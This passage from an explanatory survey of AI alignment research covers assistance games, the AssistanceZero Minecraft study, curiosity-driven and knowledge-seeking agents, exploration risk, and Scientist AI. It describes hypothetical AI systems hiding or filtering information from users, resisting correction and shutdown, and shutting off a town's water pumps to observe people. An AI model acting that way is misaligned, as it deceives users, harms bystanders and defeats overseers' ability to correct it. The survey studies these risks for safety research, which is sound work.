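A robot that plans this way also asks only questions that could change what it does. If the kitchen has only cherries, it has no reason to ask about apples. It can also learn from the person's incidental actions, such as taking the cherries out of the freezer.

Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, applies the same idea to the traces people leave behind. A robot that knows broken vases are hard to mend can infer from an unbroken one that somebody wants it whole. This evidence is most useful for learning what should be left as it is, which people often forget to mention. But a robot that relied on it alone would favour the status quo. In the interview, Shah says a robot that assumes people are roughly rational might conclude from aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about hunger abroad. The dissertation therefore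 suggests using this evidence to form a prior, which the robot updates as it interacts with people.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) reports simulations in which an assistant that advises a person did significantly better than systems that first learn the person's reward and then make the decisions themselves.

### Why assistance games are hard to solve

A machine in an assistance game has to weigh each action's effect on the world against what it will learn from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn the game into a problem for a single planner, but each of that planner's actions includes a table listing what the person would do under every possible goal. With five human actions and 20 possible goals, there are $5^{20}$ such tables, or about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement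 Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and Fisac, 2018) gives a method that avoids considering every table, but it relies on the person knowing her own goal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who must learn to understand each other over many rounds. In the long run, its algorithms earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless certain hard problems have fast randomised solutions, which few computer scientists expect. The total shortfall from 63% grows as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so making the average shortfall ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

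The guarantee makes two strong assumptions. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original assistance game doesn't allow, and the person follows a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes her strategy. Real people don't follow such an algorithm, so an assistant also needs a model of what they will do.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Before 2025, most of the assistance games that researchers had solved had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both get 1 point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

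Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant easily learned to build a house it could see, but gave no help when the house was hidden. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself and giving it extra training on correct placement helped slightly. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

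Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves and plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero knows the rules for winning, while AssistanceZero has to predict what counts as success:

1. The network reads the history of the game. It predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next.
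2. The search tries an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predictions and works out what the grid would look like.
3. It scores the result by averaging the reward over the network's predictions about the house.
4. It repeats this to look further ahead, using the network's estimate of the return beyond the point where it stops.
5. The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

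Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a stone block belongs at some position. Placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the probability is only 0.4, placing it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the uncertain assistant does better to wait until the person's actions make the plan clearer, and it does wait, as the theory predicts.

During training, the developers compare the network's predictions with the real blueprint, so they need a large collection of goals already written down in full. Such collections exist for Minecraft houses, but not for everything a person might want from a general assistant.

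### Choosing a model of the person

Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated people to train with, so they recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. They then compared three kinds of model. Models trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible predicted human actions poorly and worked far too fast. After five minutes they had finished at least 96% of a house, compared with 42% for real people. Models trained to imitate the recorded players predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, apparently because their errors compounded. After ten minutes, the imitation model that predicted best had finished 41% of a house, compared with 80% for real people. Combining that model with a search for good moves raised this to 75%.

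The researchers trained a separate assistant with each of eight such models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. One of those models was close to Boltzmann rationality, an assumption that Skalse and Abate had found unreliable for inferring rewards.

Other experiments suggest that the assistant's model of the person matters. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, an assistant that inferred a simulated person's biases and allowed for them outperformed one that didn't. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that assuming people act almost optimally can fail when they are still finding out what they like. Someone who visits a different café every day may only be looking for a favourite, but a machine could infer that she values variety.

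### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The second was a copy of the first, fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table gives averages on houses outside the training set. The first three rows use a cloned player, and the rest use the clone combined with search.

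| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

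AssistanceZero saved the simulated person much more work than either imitator, but the fine-tuned assistant was at a disadvantage because it learned from only nine sessions with the human expert. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat that method. Raters would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, which are hard to evaluate in isolation.

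In the study with real people, 16 participants did a practice round and then built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's behaviors matched the theory. It dug out a foundation once the player had outlined it, and when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

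Searching ahead was essential in training but not afterwards. With the search switched off, the trained network still built 27.3% of the house when playing with the cloned player. The theorems about assistance games describe a machine that calculates the expected reward of its options under its current beliefs, whereas this network had learned to choose good actions directly. Like the CoinRun agent, it may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in situations like those in training. The test houses were new to it but came from the same collection as the training houses.

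### When a helpful machine hides information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study cases where people see less than Minecraft players, who can see everything their assistant builds. An assistant *interferes* with a person's observations if another action would have given her more information while having the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

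Sharing a person's reward often makes an assistant more open with her. Suppose the assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and has a 50% chance of success. If the person then runs an experiment, she gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without an error log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on the log, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas a system trained on human ratings can have a reason to hide them.

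The incentive changes when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. In another example, she asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other programs, and it has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version she picks will work.

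Emmons and colleagues proved that at least one optimal plan avoids such interference if the assistant has no private information or can tell the person everything it knows. If it can't tell her, deleting the versions still gives her useful information as long as she knows the assistant's policy, because she can infer that every version left on the list is compatible. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the incentive to interfere to remain even when an assistant can send text.

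An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose a woman is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to learn whether she would prefer one with a powerful graphics processor. It can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This can be the best policy if she chooses whichever option looks better to her. If she and the assistant can tell each other everything they know, the assistant doesn't need to mislead her.

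Human error gives an assistant another reason to withhold information, even if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a program. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. With the summary, she values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, she chooses it 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly almost every time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and her average falls to 3.86. The assistant therefore shows her the summary. This result depends on people making more mistakes when less is at stake, as the model assumes.

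In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. When she chose almost at random, hiding four was best, which amounted to choosing for her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff.

All these assistants have exactly the same goal as the person, so their interference helps her on average. But a machine with the wrong goal could also delete items from a list, and she might not be able to tell the difference. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they filter information and let people override the filter.

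### Shutdown, correction and language models

The Minecraft study did not test shutdown, because players could move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, but couldn't switch the assistant off. The assistant also lost nothing by accepting a correction, since removing a wrong block raised their shared score. A harder test would involve an assistant that was confident the person had made a mistake, or one that knew much more than the person did. Garber and colleagues proved that if a machine knows everything the person knows, it has at least one optimal plan in which it never waits for the person's decision.

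Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model in an assistance game. The model, acting as the assistant, would chat with a second model playing a person with a particular task, but would not see the task description. A third model, which could see the description, would judge whether the conversation had achieved the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and little to gain from fooling the simulated person. But it could still gain by fooling the judge, whose verdict would be a proxy for what real people want. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge, although a model can learn to exploit tests too.

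Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) apply related ideas to software. They model an assistive interface as a passive part that responds predictably to the user and an active assistant that keeps rearranging that part to improve the user's experience. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, both listed in Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, describe training an assistant to increase people's influence over what happens, so it doesn't have to work out their goals first. This avoids some of the problems of inferring a reward, but designers could still get the measure of influence wrong.

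### Teams that share a known reward

Researchers also use "cooperative" to describe training several machines to maximise one common reward. Emmons and colleagues note that their assistance games are computationally equivalent to two-player team problems of this kind. However, only the person in an assistance game knows the reward, while in ordinary team training the designers set it in advance and it doesn't depend on what anyone turns out to want.

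Suppose a company trains a fleet of warehouse robots to maximise their total deliveries. The robots may learn to make way for each other and share the work, perhaps through habits that an unfamiliar robot wouldn't understand. A worker then orders them to stop because they are blocking a fire exit. If stopping means 40 fewer deliveries, obeying lowers their return by 40, and the order gives them no reason to value the deliveries less. In an assistance game, the same order would be evidence that the worker cares more about the exit than about 40 parcels. The fleet has a fixed objective, so it has reason to resist correction, like the dumping robot. Adding the worker to the team wouldn't change this if the robots still maximised deliveries, because they would value her actions only for their effect on that total.

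## What does a curious machine pursue, and what harm can that do?

The methods so far all get their goals from people, who write a reward, demonstrate a task or give orders. A curiosity-driven machine computes its own reward from how new or informative its experience is. Researchers use such intrinsic rewards mainly because ordinary rewards can be too rare to learn from. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play, so a machine that acts at random hardly ever scores. Some people also hope a machine that tries to understand the world would be safer than one that tries to maximize a score.

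### Rewards for surprise

The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built an agent that predicts the result of each action and earns more reward the further off it is. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of numbers with which a network summarises the state $s$, and let $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ be the agent's prediction of the next summary. The reward is

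$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets its size. If the agent predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the summary turns out to be (0.5, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward is 0.125. As the agent gets used to a place, its predictions there improve and the reward shrinks, which makes other places more attractive.

The contents of the summary matter. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting every pixel would keep earning reward by watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the summary by using it to infer which action the agent took between two successive states. The leaves don't help with this, so the summary can omit them. With this reward alone, and no points from the game, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

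*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tried similar rewards in 54 environments, again without external rewards. In about three-quarters of the 48 Atari games, the curious agent scored more points than one that acted at random. The paper suggests this is because game designers show players new things as they progress. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than random play. In Pong, it learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning. When two curious agents played each other, their rallies became so long that they broke the program running the game.

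Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, reward novelty without predicting what happens next. They take a network $f$ with random parameters, which never change, and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output on everything the agent sees. The reward for an observation $x$ is

$$r = \lVert\hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The second network copies the random network's arbitrary output well only on observations like those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign that the agent is seeing something new. Without any points from the game, agents with this reward consistently found more than half the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers added the game's own points, the best agent often found 22 of the 24.

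### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static. It can never predict the next image, so the reward never runs out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. With the television there, the agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although it sometimes succeeded eventually.

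Pathak and colleagues' summary can leave out a television that the agent doesn't control, because the images contain no information about the agent's actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this protection fails if the agent has a remote control, since the picture then depends partly on what the agent does.

Randomness in an agent's own actions can trap it just as a noisy television can. Burda and colleagues ran the game Montezuma's Revenge with a setting that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for the agent with the random-network reward and 4,753 for human players. The random-network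 agent had no such reason to stay at the doorway, because both rooms soon became familiar.

Another remedy is to reward what the agent learns. Suppose it gives a weight $w(\nu)$ to each possible description $\nu$ of how the world works. After a history $h$, the expected information gain of an action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(w(\cdot\mid h,a,o)\,\big\|\,w(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big],$$

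the average distance that the next observation $o$ will move those weights.

Suppose a room contains a screen that turns black or white at random at every step, and a closed box that holds either a red ball or a blue one. If we measure surprise as $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to what it saw, each look at the screen gives a surprise of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The first look in the box gives the same amount, but later looks give none. An agent that seeks surprise can therefore get a total of about 69 by watching the screen for 100 steps.

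An information-seeking agent that already knows the screen is random gains nothing from watching it and 0.69 nats from opening the box. If it doesn't know how often the screen turns white, and starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, it can expect to gain 0.19 nats from its first look at the screen. After 50 white screens and 50 black ones, it can expect only about 0.005 nats from the next look. The agent can soon learn more by doing other things, provided that its descriptions of the world allow for chance. If they were all deterministic, every flicker would rule some of them out and so count as information.

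Calculating exact information gain for a large network takes too much computation. *VIME* (2016) approximates it by giving the agent's model of the world a probability distribution over its parameters and rewarding the agent for changes in that distribution. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards the agent for improving its predictions. It compares this reward with older ones in a grid world where half the squares show new random pixels at every visit.

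### The attraction of danger

Curiosity replaces the external reward with another objective, which training still maximises. Pathak and colleagues' agent seeks the highest expected sum of its rewards, as the dumping robot does. The designer fixes the rule that computes the reward in advance and can get it wrong. In Pong, a mild case, keeping the ball in play was a good way to see new things but a poor way to win.

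More worryingly, Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often interacted repeatedly with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them.

Death carries no special penalty for a purely curious agent either. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying was treated like any other event. The agents still learned to avoid it, but only because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. If death had led somewhere new, the curiosity reward would have favoured dying.

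Like the dumping robot, a curious machine has reason to resist being switched off, because it would lose future reward. It may learn something from hearing an order to stop, but it learns nothing more by obeying it.

### Curiosity in language-model training

Language models meet the same shortage of rewards when developers train them to reason, because often only the final answer earns a score. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists intrinsic rewards among the ways to make a model try more varied reasoning. (Developers also use novelty rewards to search for a model's failures, which is a form of adversarial training.)

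Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that it was unlikely to give. For an answer of $T$ tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$ to a question $q$, the bonus is the average surprise per token,

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q)}.$$

A model that simply maximised this could write strange nonsense. The researchers therefore cap the bonus according to the score $r$ for correctness, so that the total reward is

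$$r + \omega\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right).$$

$\omega$, $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are settings, and $\omega$ usually shrinks during training. With $\omega = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$, a wrong answer that scores −1 can gain at most 0.5, so its total stays negative. The method raised results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, by about 3 points. The model's confidence gradually became less related to whether it was right, and the method slowed this decline.

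Some other methods don't check whether answers are correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), for example, rewards the model according to how consistently its lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, and adds a curiosity reward, so both parts of the reward come from the model itself. *Count Counts* (2025), by contrast, keeps the task reward and adds a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning, using a small network to estimate how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before.

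In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues object to calling this curiosity, because the bonus in methods such as CDE measures the model's own output. In their view, a curious system must predict how its environment will respond to its actions and use the results to improve its predictions. It must also choose actions for what it will learn from them, and retain what it has learned after the observations have left its context. For example, an agent studying a new material explores randomly if it generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

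If Amayuelas and colleagues are right, we can learn little about the dangers of a curious AI from training such as CDE. Its bonus is a small addition to a task reward, and most of the risk comes from the task reward. The larger questions are about a machine whose only aim is knowledge.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes such a machine in theory. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward maximiser, which considers every computable environment and could not run on any real computer. Orseau's agent has the goal of exploring its world completely, so unlike AIXI, it doesn't need a teacher to define its rewards.

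Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define this goal with the utility function $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with the history $h$. The agent therefore acts to rule out as much of that weight as possible by some distant time.

They then give several ideal agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The agents respond differently:

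- One that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward for ever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it does this once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box works.
- If an agent's goal is to observe a certain result, it can have the box display that result whenever this is quicker than achieving it.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict, which blinds it to the world.
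- The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box, since it already knows what it told the box to show.

Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain possible, all containing a delusion box. If the agent watches images of its own choosing, it rules out none of them, but one look at the real world that settles a yes-or-no question can rule out four. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, though it might try it out. Their argument is informal and concerns an agent that already knows its environment, but they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

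In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau said that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake by manipulating its environment. He also acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds and might stare at a badly tuned television forever. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau et al. replace that agent's goal with information gain. They show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

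This removes the incentive to falsify a reward signal but leaves the other safety problems unsolved. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite an agent's code. Under some conditions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent has other aims, but it too must prevent changes to its code, including corrections by people, because otherwise it could no longer choose informative actions.

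Nothing in its goal protects people either. Suppose the agent can watch a town's water pumps or shut them off. It is 99% sure that the pumps will keep working if it leaves them alone, so it expects to gain only about 0.06 nats of information by watching them. It considers four responses by the townspeople to losing their water equally likely, so it expects to gain $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats, by shutting the pumps off. It therefore prefers to shut them off, and the suffering that follows counts only as something to observe. A reward-seeking agent that had taken over its own reward signal might have no further interest in the pumps.

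### Why trying everything is dangerous

Exploring can also destroy an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that maximise an external reward and explore to learn how to get it. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected return and the best it could achieve from its current position approaches zero. The paper scales returns so that 1 means receiving the maximum reward for ever.

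This standard is weaker than it sounds. An agent trapped where every action earns 0 meets it, because no action would be better. But Cohen and colleagues proved that to meet even this standard, an agent must take every risk that stays open to it.

The proof assumes that the agent's expected return in the real environment never approaches the maximum of 1 (the *No Heaven* assumption). Otherwise, the agent might already be getting almost that much and have little to gain from trying anything else. Now suppose the agent keeps passing a red button.

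1. Assume that it presses the button only a limited number of times, say three.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth press, and after that gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never presses a fourth time, so nothing it sees can rule this environment out.
3. In that environment, pressing the button would bring a return of 1 every time the agent passes. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual return stays below 1 by some fixed amount. It therefore falls short of the best possible return again and again, without end.
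4. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment. The agent must therefore press a fourth time and, by the same argument, a fifth and so on for ever. The proof extends this to plans of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. Suppose every press has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent. It survives 1,000 presses with a probability of 37% and 10,000 presses with a probability of about 0.005%. Since it never stops pressing, the probability that it survives for ever is 0.

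Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they call its inaccessibility incapacitation, because almost any capable agent in the real world has some way to destroy itself. For a weaker kind of optimality, which concerns only the agent's average performance, they proved that the event happens or the agent stops having regular opportunities to cause it.

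The event could equally be a disaster for people. An agent with this guarantee would eventually cause it unless something, such as a good set of locks, took away its ability to do so.

The theorem puts no limit on how long any of this would take, and it applies only to agents with an extremely demanding guarantee, which AIXI lacks. In an example from the paper, an agent can get a reward of 0.5 at every step from a safe action, or try another action that might one day start to give 1 at every step forever. After the other action has failed at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that it will never give that reward. Trying again would have an expected return of at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops exploring and never finds out whether it is missing the higher reward.

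Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then reversible, and the agent loses only time by trying everything. Atari games are close to this because they restart after every death, so an agent that plays with skulls loses very little. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed for such environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, where some mistakes are irreversible.

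Orseau's later agent avoids inescapable traps, but no agent can avoid a trap it has no reason to suspect. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two untried actions, one permanently good and the other permanently bad. An agent would need outside help to tell which is which.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, an agent called Mentee, gets that help from a mentor. When Mentee isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs. When it explores, it hands control to the mentor and learns from what happens. It hands over control with probability

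$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}c_m\Big[\min(1,\ \eta I_{m,0}/m)+\dots+\min(1,\ \eta I_{m,m-1}/m)\Big],\qquad c_m=\frac{1}{m^3+m^2}.$$

Here $I_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. It includes information about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. The bracket has $m$ terms, none above 1, and the sum of $m\,c_m$ over all $m$ is 1, so $\beta$ is a valid probability. The number $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks. Counting recent expectations as well as the present one makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control long enough to finish a long experiment.

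The paper proves that the probability of asking falls to 0, and that Mentee's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's. Both results depend on Mentee starting with only a finite amount to learn. If it kept asking often, it would gain an infinite amount of information. Once it has nothing more to learn from following the mentor, it can accurately predict the mentor's return and would notice if its own were lower.

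Unlike an imitator that asks a demonstrator for help, Mentee can learn to do better than its mentor, but it can also do things no mentor would do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly believed a dangerous action was safe. It also maximises a fixed reward, and the mentor does not correct errors in that reward.

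They considered a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions, which would interfere less with an otherwise successful agent. But they think people in complicated environments often avoid dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed one.

In the experiment, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. About one square in five held a trap that gave −30 at every later step. The mentor used the traps' locations to avoid them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents that are asymptotically optimal in theory but explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its steps.

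The result is more impressive because the mentor was a poor player. But the mentor knew where every trap was, and no human mentor would know that in a new field of science or a new kind of market.

### Would a curious AI keep people safe?

Elon Musk based a safety plan on curiosity when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes and criticises the plan. Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine with a moral code could easily flip to the opposite one.

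The argument has some merit. A machine whose goal is to keep learning has a reason to preserve whatever it hasn't finished studying, and a living civilisation would take much longer to understand than a dead planet.

Alexander's main reply is that being interesting to a machine would give people little protection. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. A curious machine might make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the other half. It might also dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, if it judged that a more efficient way to study them. And it could lose interest, as scientists did when they kept colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen and then moved on to other experiments.

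The formulas support him. Information gain from any one source tends to fall as the machine learns, as it did with the black and white screen. Prediction error can stay high, but static produces more of it than people do. Neither quantity increases because someone is happy or free. A designer could try to define "interesting" to include happiness and freedom, but that would mean writing human values into the reward, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

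Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give a machine this goal reliably. Developers could reward behaviour that looks curious and get a machine whose goal differs from curiosity in ways that training never revealed, as happened with the coin in CoinRun. For instance, a machine that had learned to maximise its certainty about every atom in the solar system might explore a great deal at first. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because empty space is the easiest thing to be certain about. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

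Byrnes, who argued that open-ended learning would make AI ruthless, thinks that some curiosity drive is probably essential early in training. But he expects it to make the machine's aims worse, because it competes with concern for people. In his example, he is trapped in a burning house while an AI hesitates between saving him and finding out how people behave when on fire.

A commenter replied that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose. Byrnes answered that a capable machine can seek information because it is useful. People read boring books when they need to know what is in them, and a chess program learns to protect its queen without any built-in desire to do so. He thinks developers might be able to switch off the curiosity drive once a system is capable enough. The robot in an assistance game also seeks information as a means to an end, since it learns about a person's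 wishes only to serve them better. If Byrnes is right, a capable machine does not need curiosity as a final goal in order to learn.

Musk's position had changed little by October 2026. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, published in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he named the pursuit of truth and curiosity about the universe as the most important principles for a safe AI. He added that forcing a model to accept two contradictory claims could drive it to something like madness. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which killed its crew to resolve the conflict between its orders to take them to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them.

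This is a reason not to train a model to deceive, but an entirely truthful AI can still treat people as specimens. Musk also doubted that people could stay in control of a far more intelligent machine. He expected it to watch people from a distance without ruling them, much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. The comparison supports much of Alexander's argument, because chimpanzees don't decide how large the reserve is and depend on people continuing to want one.

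### Can a machine explain the world without acting on it?

All these dangers come from a machine that acts in order to learn. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose to separate learning from acting. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations and answer questions about it, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it to speed up research, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail, for example by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

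Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent shuts off the town's water pumps to see what happens, whereas Scientist AI would report uncertainty about what the townspeople would do and have no incentive to find out.

The main doubt is whether a system can learn enough this way. Suppose that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may be good for them, or richer people may both buy more vitamins and live longer. If the records don't include wealth, both explanations can fit them, and more records of the same kind won't help. An experiment that gives the vitamin to people chosen at random would show whether it helps. Amayuelas and colleagues require a curious agent to act to learn for a similar reason: its experiments determine which hypotheses it can tell apart.

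People could run the experiments themselves. Scientist AI would estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a laboratory would decide whether to run it. But if the laboratory approved every suggestion, the two together would behave like a knowledge-seeking agent acting through people. Careful review would prevent this, but it would slow the work and become harder as the experiments became more difficult to understand. A competitor in a hurry could also connect the system to a robotic laboratory and skip the review.

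A defender could reply, as Cohen and Hutter do about planning inside an imitator, that working out the best experiment is different from wanting someone to run it. This reply is convincing for a system that learns only from fixed records, but less so if developers keep training the system on the results of experiments it suggested. Its answers then affect the data it learns from, and training could favour suggestions that make those data easier to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which used the delusion box to make its own observations predictable, is an extreme case of this failure.

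## What does training against an adversary make safe?

Imitation, inferred rewards and curiosity can all leave rare failures that ordinary tests miss. Adversarial training sets the learner against an opponent that looks for those failures. Developers use such opponents in two ways. In adversarial imitation, the opponent is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. In robustness training, the opponent searches for inputs on which the learner fails, and the learner trains on those inputs.

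### An opponent that judges imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method now known as GAIL. Its opponent is a *discriminator*, a network that looks at a state $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the learner. The two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

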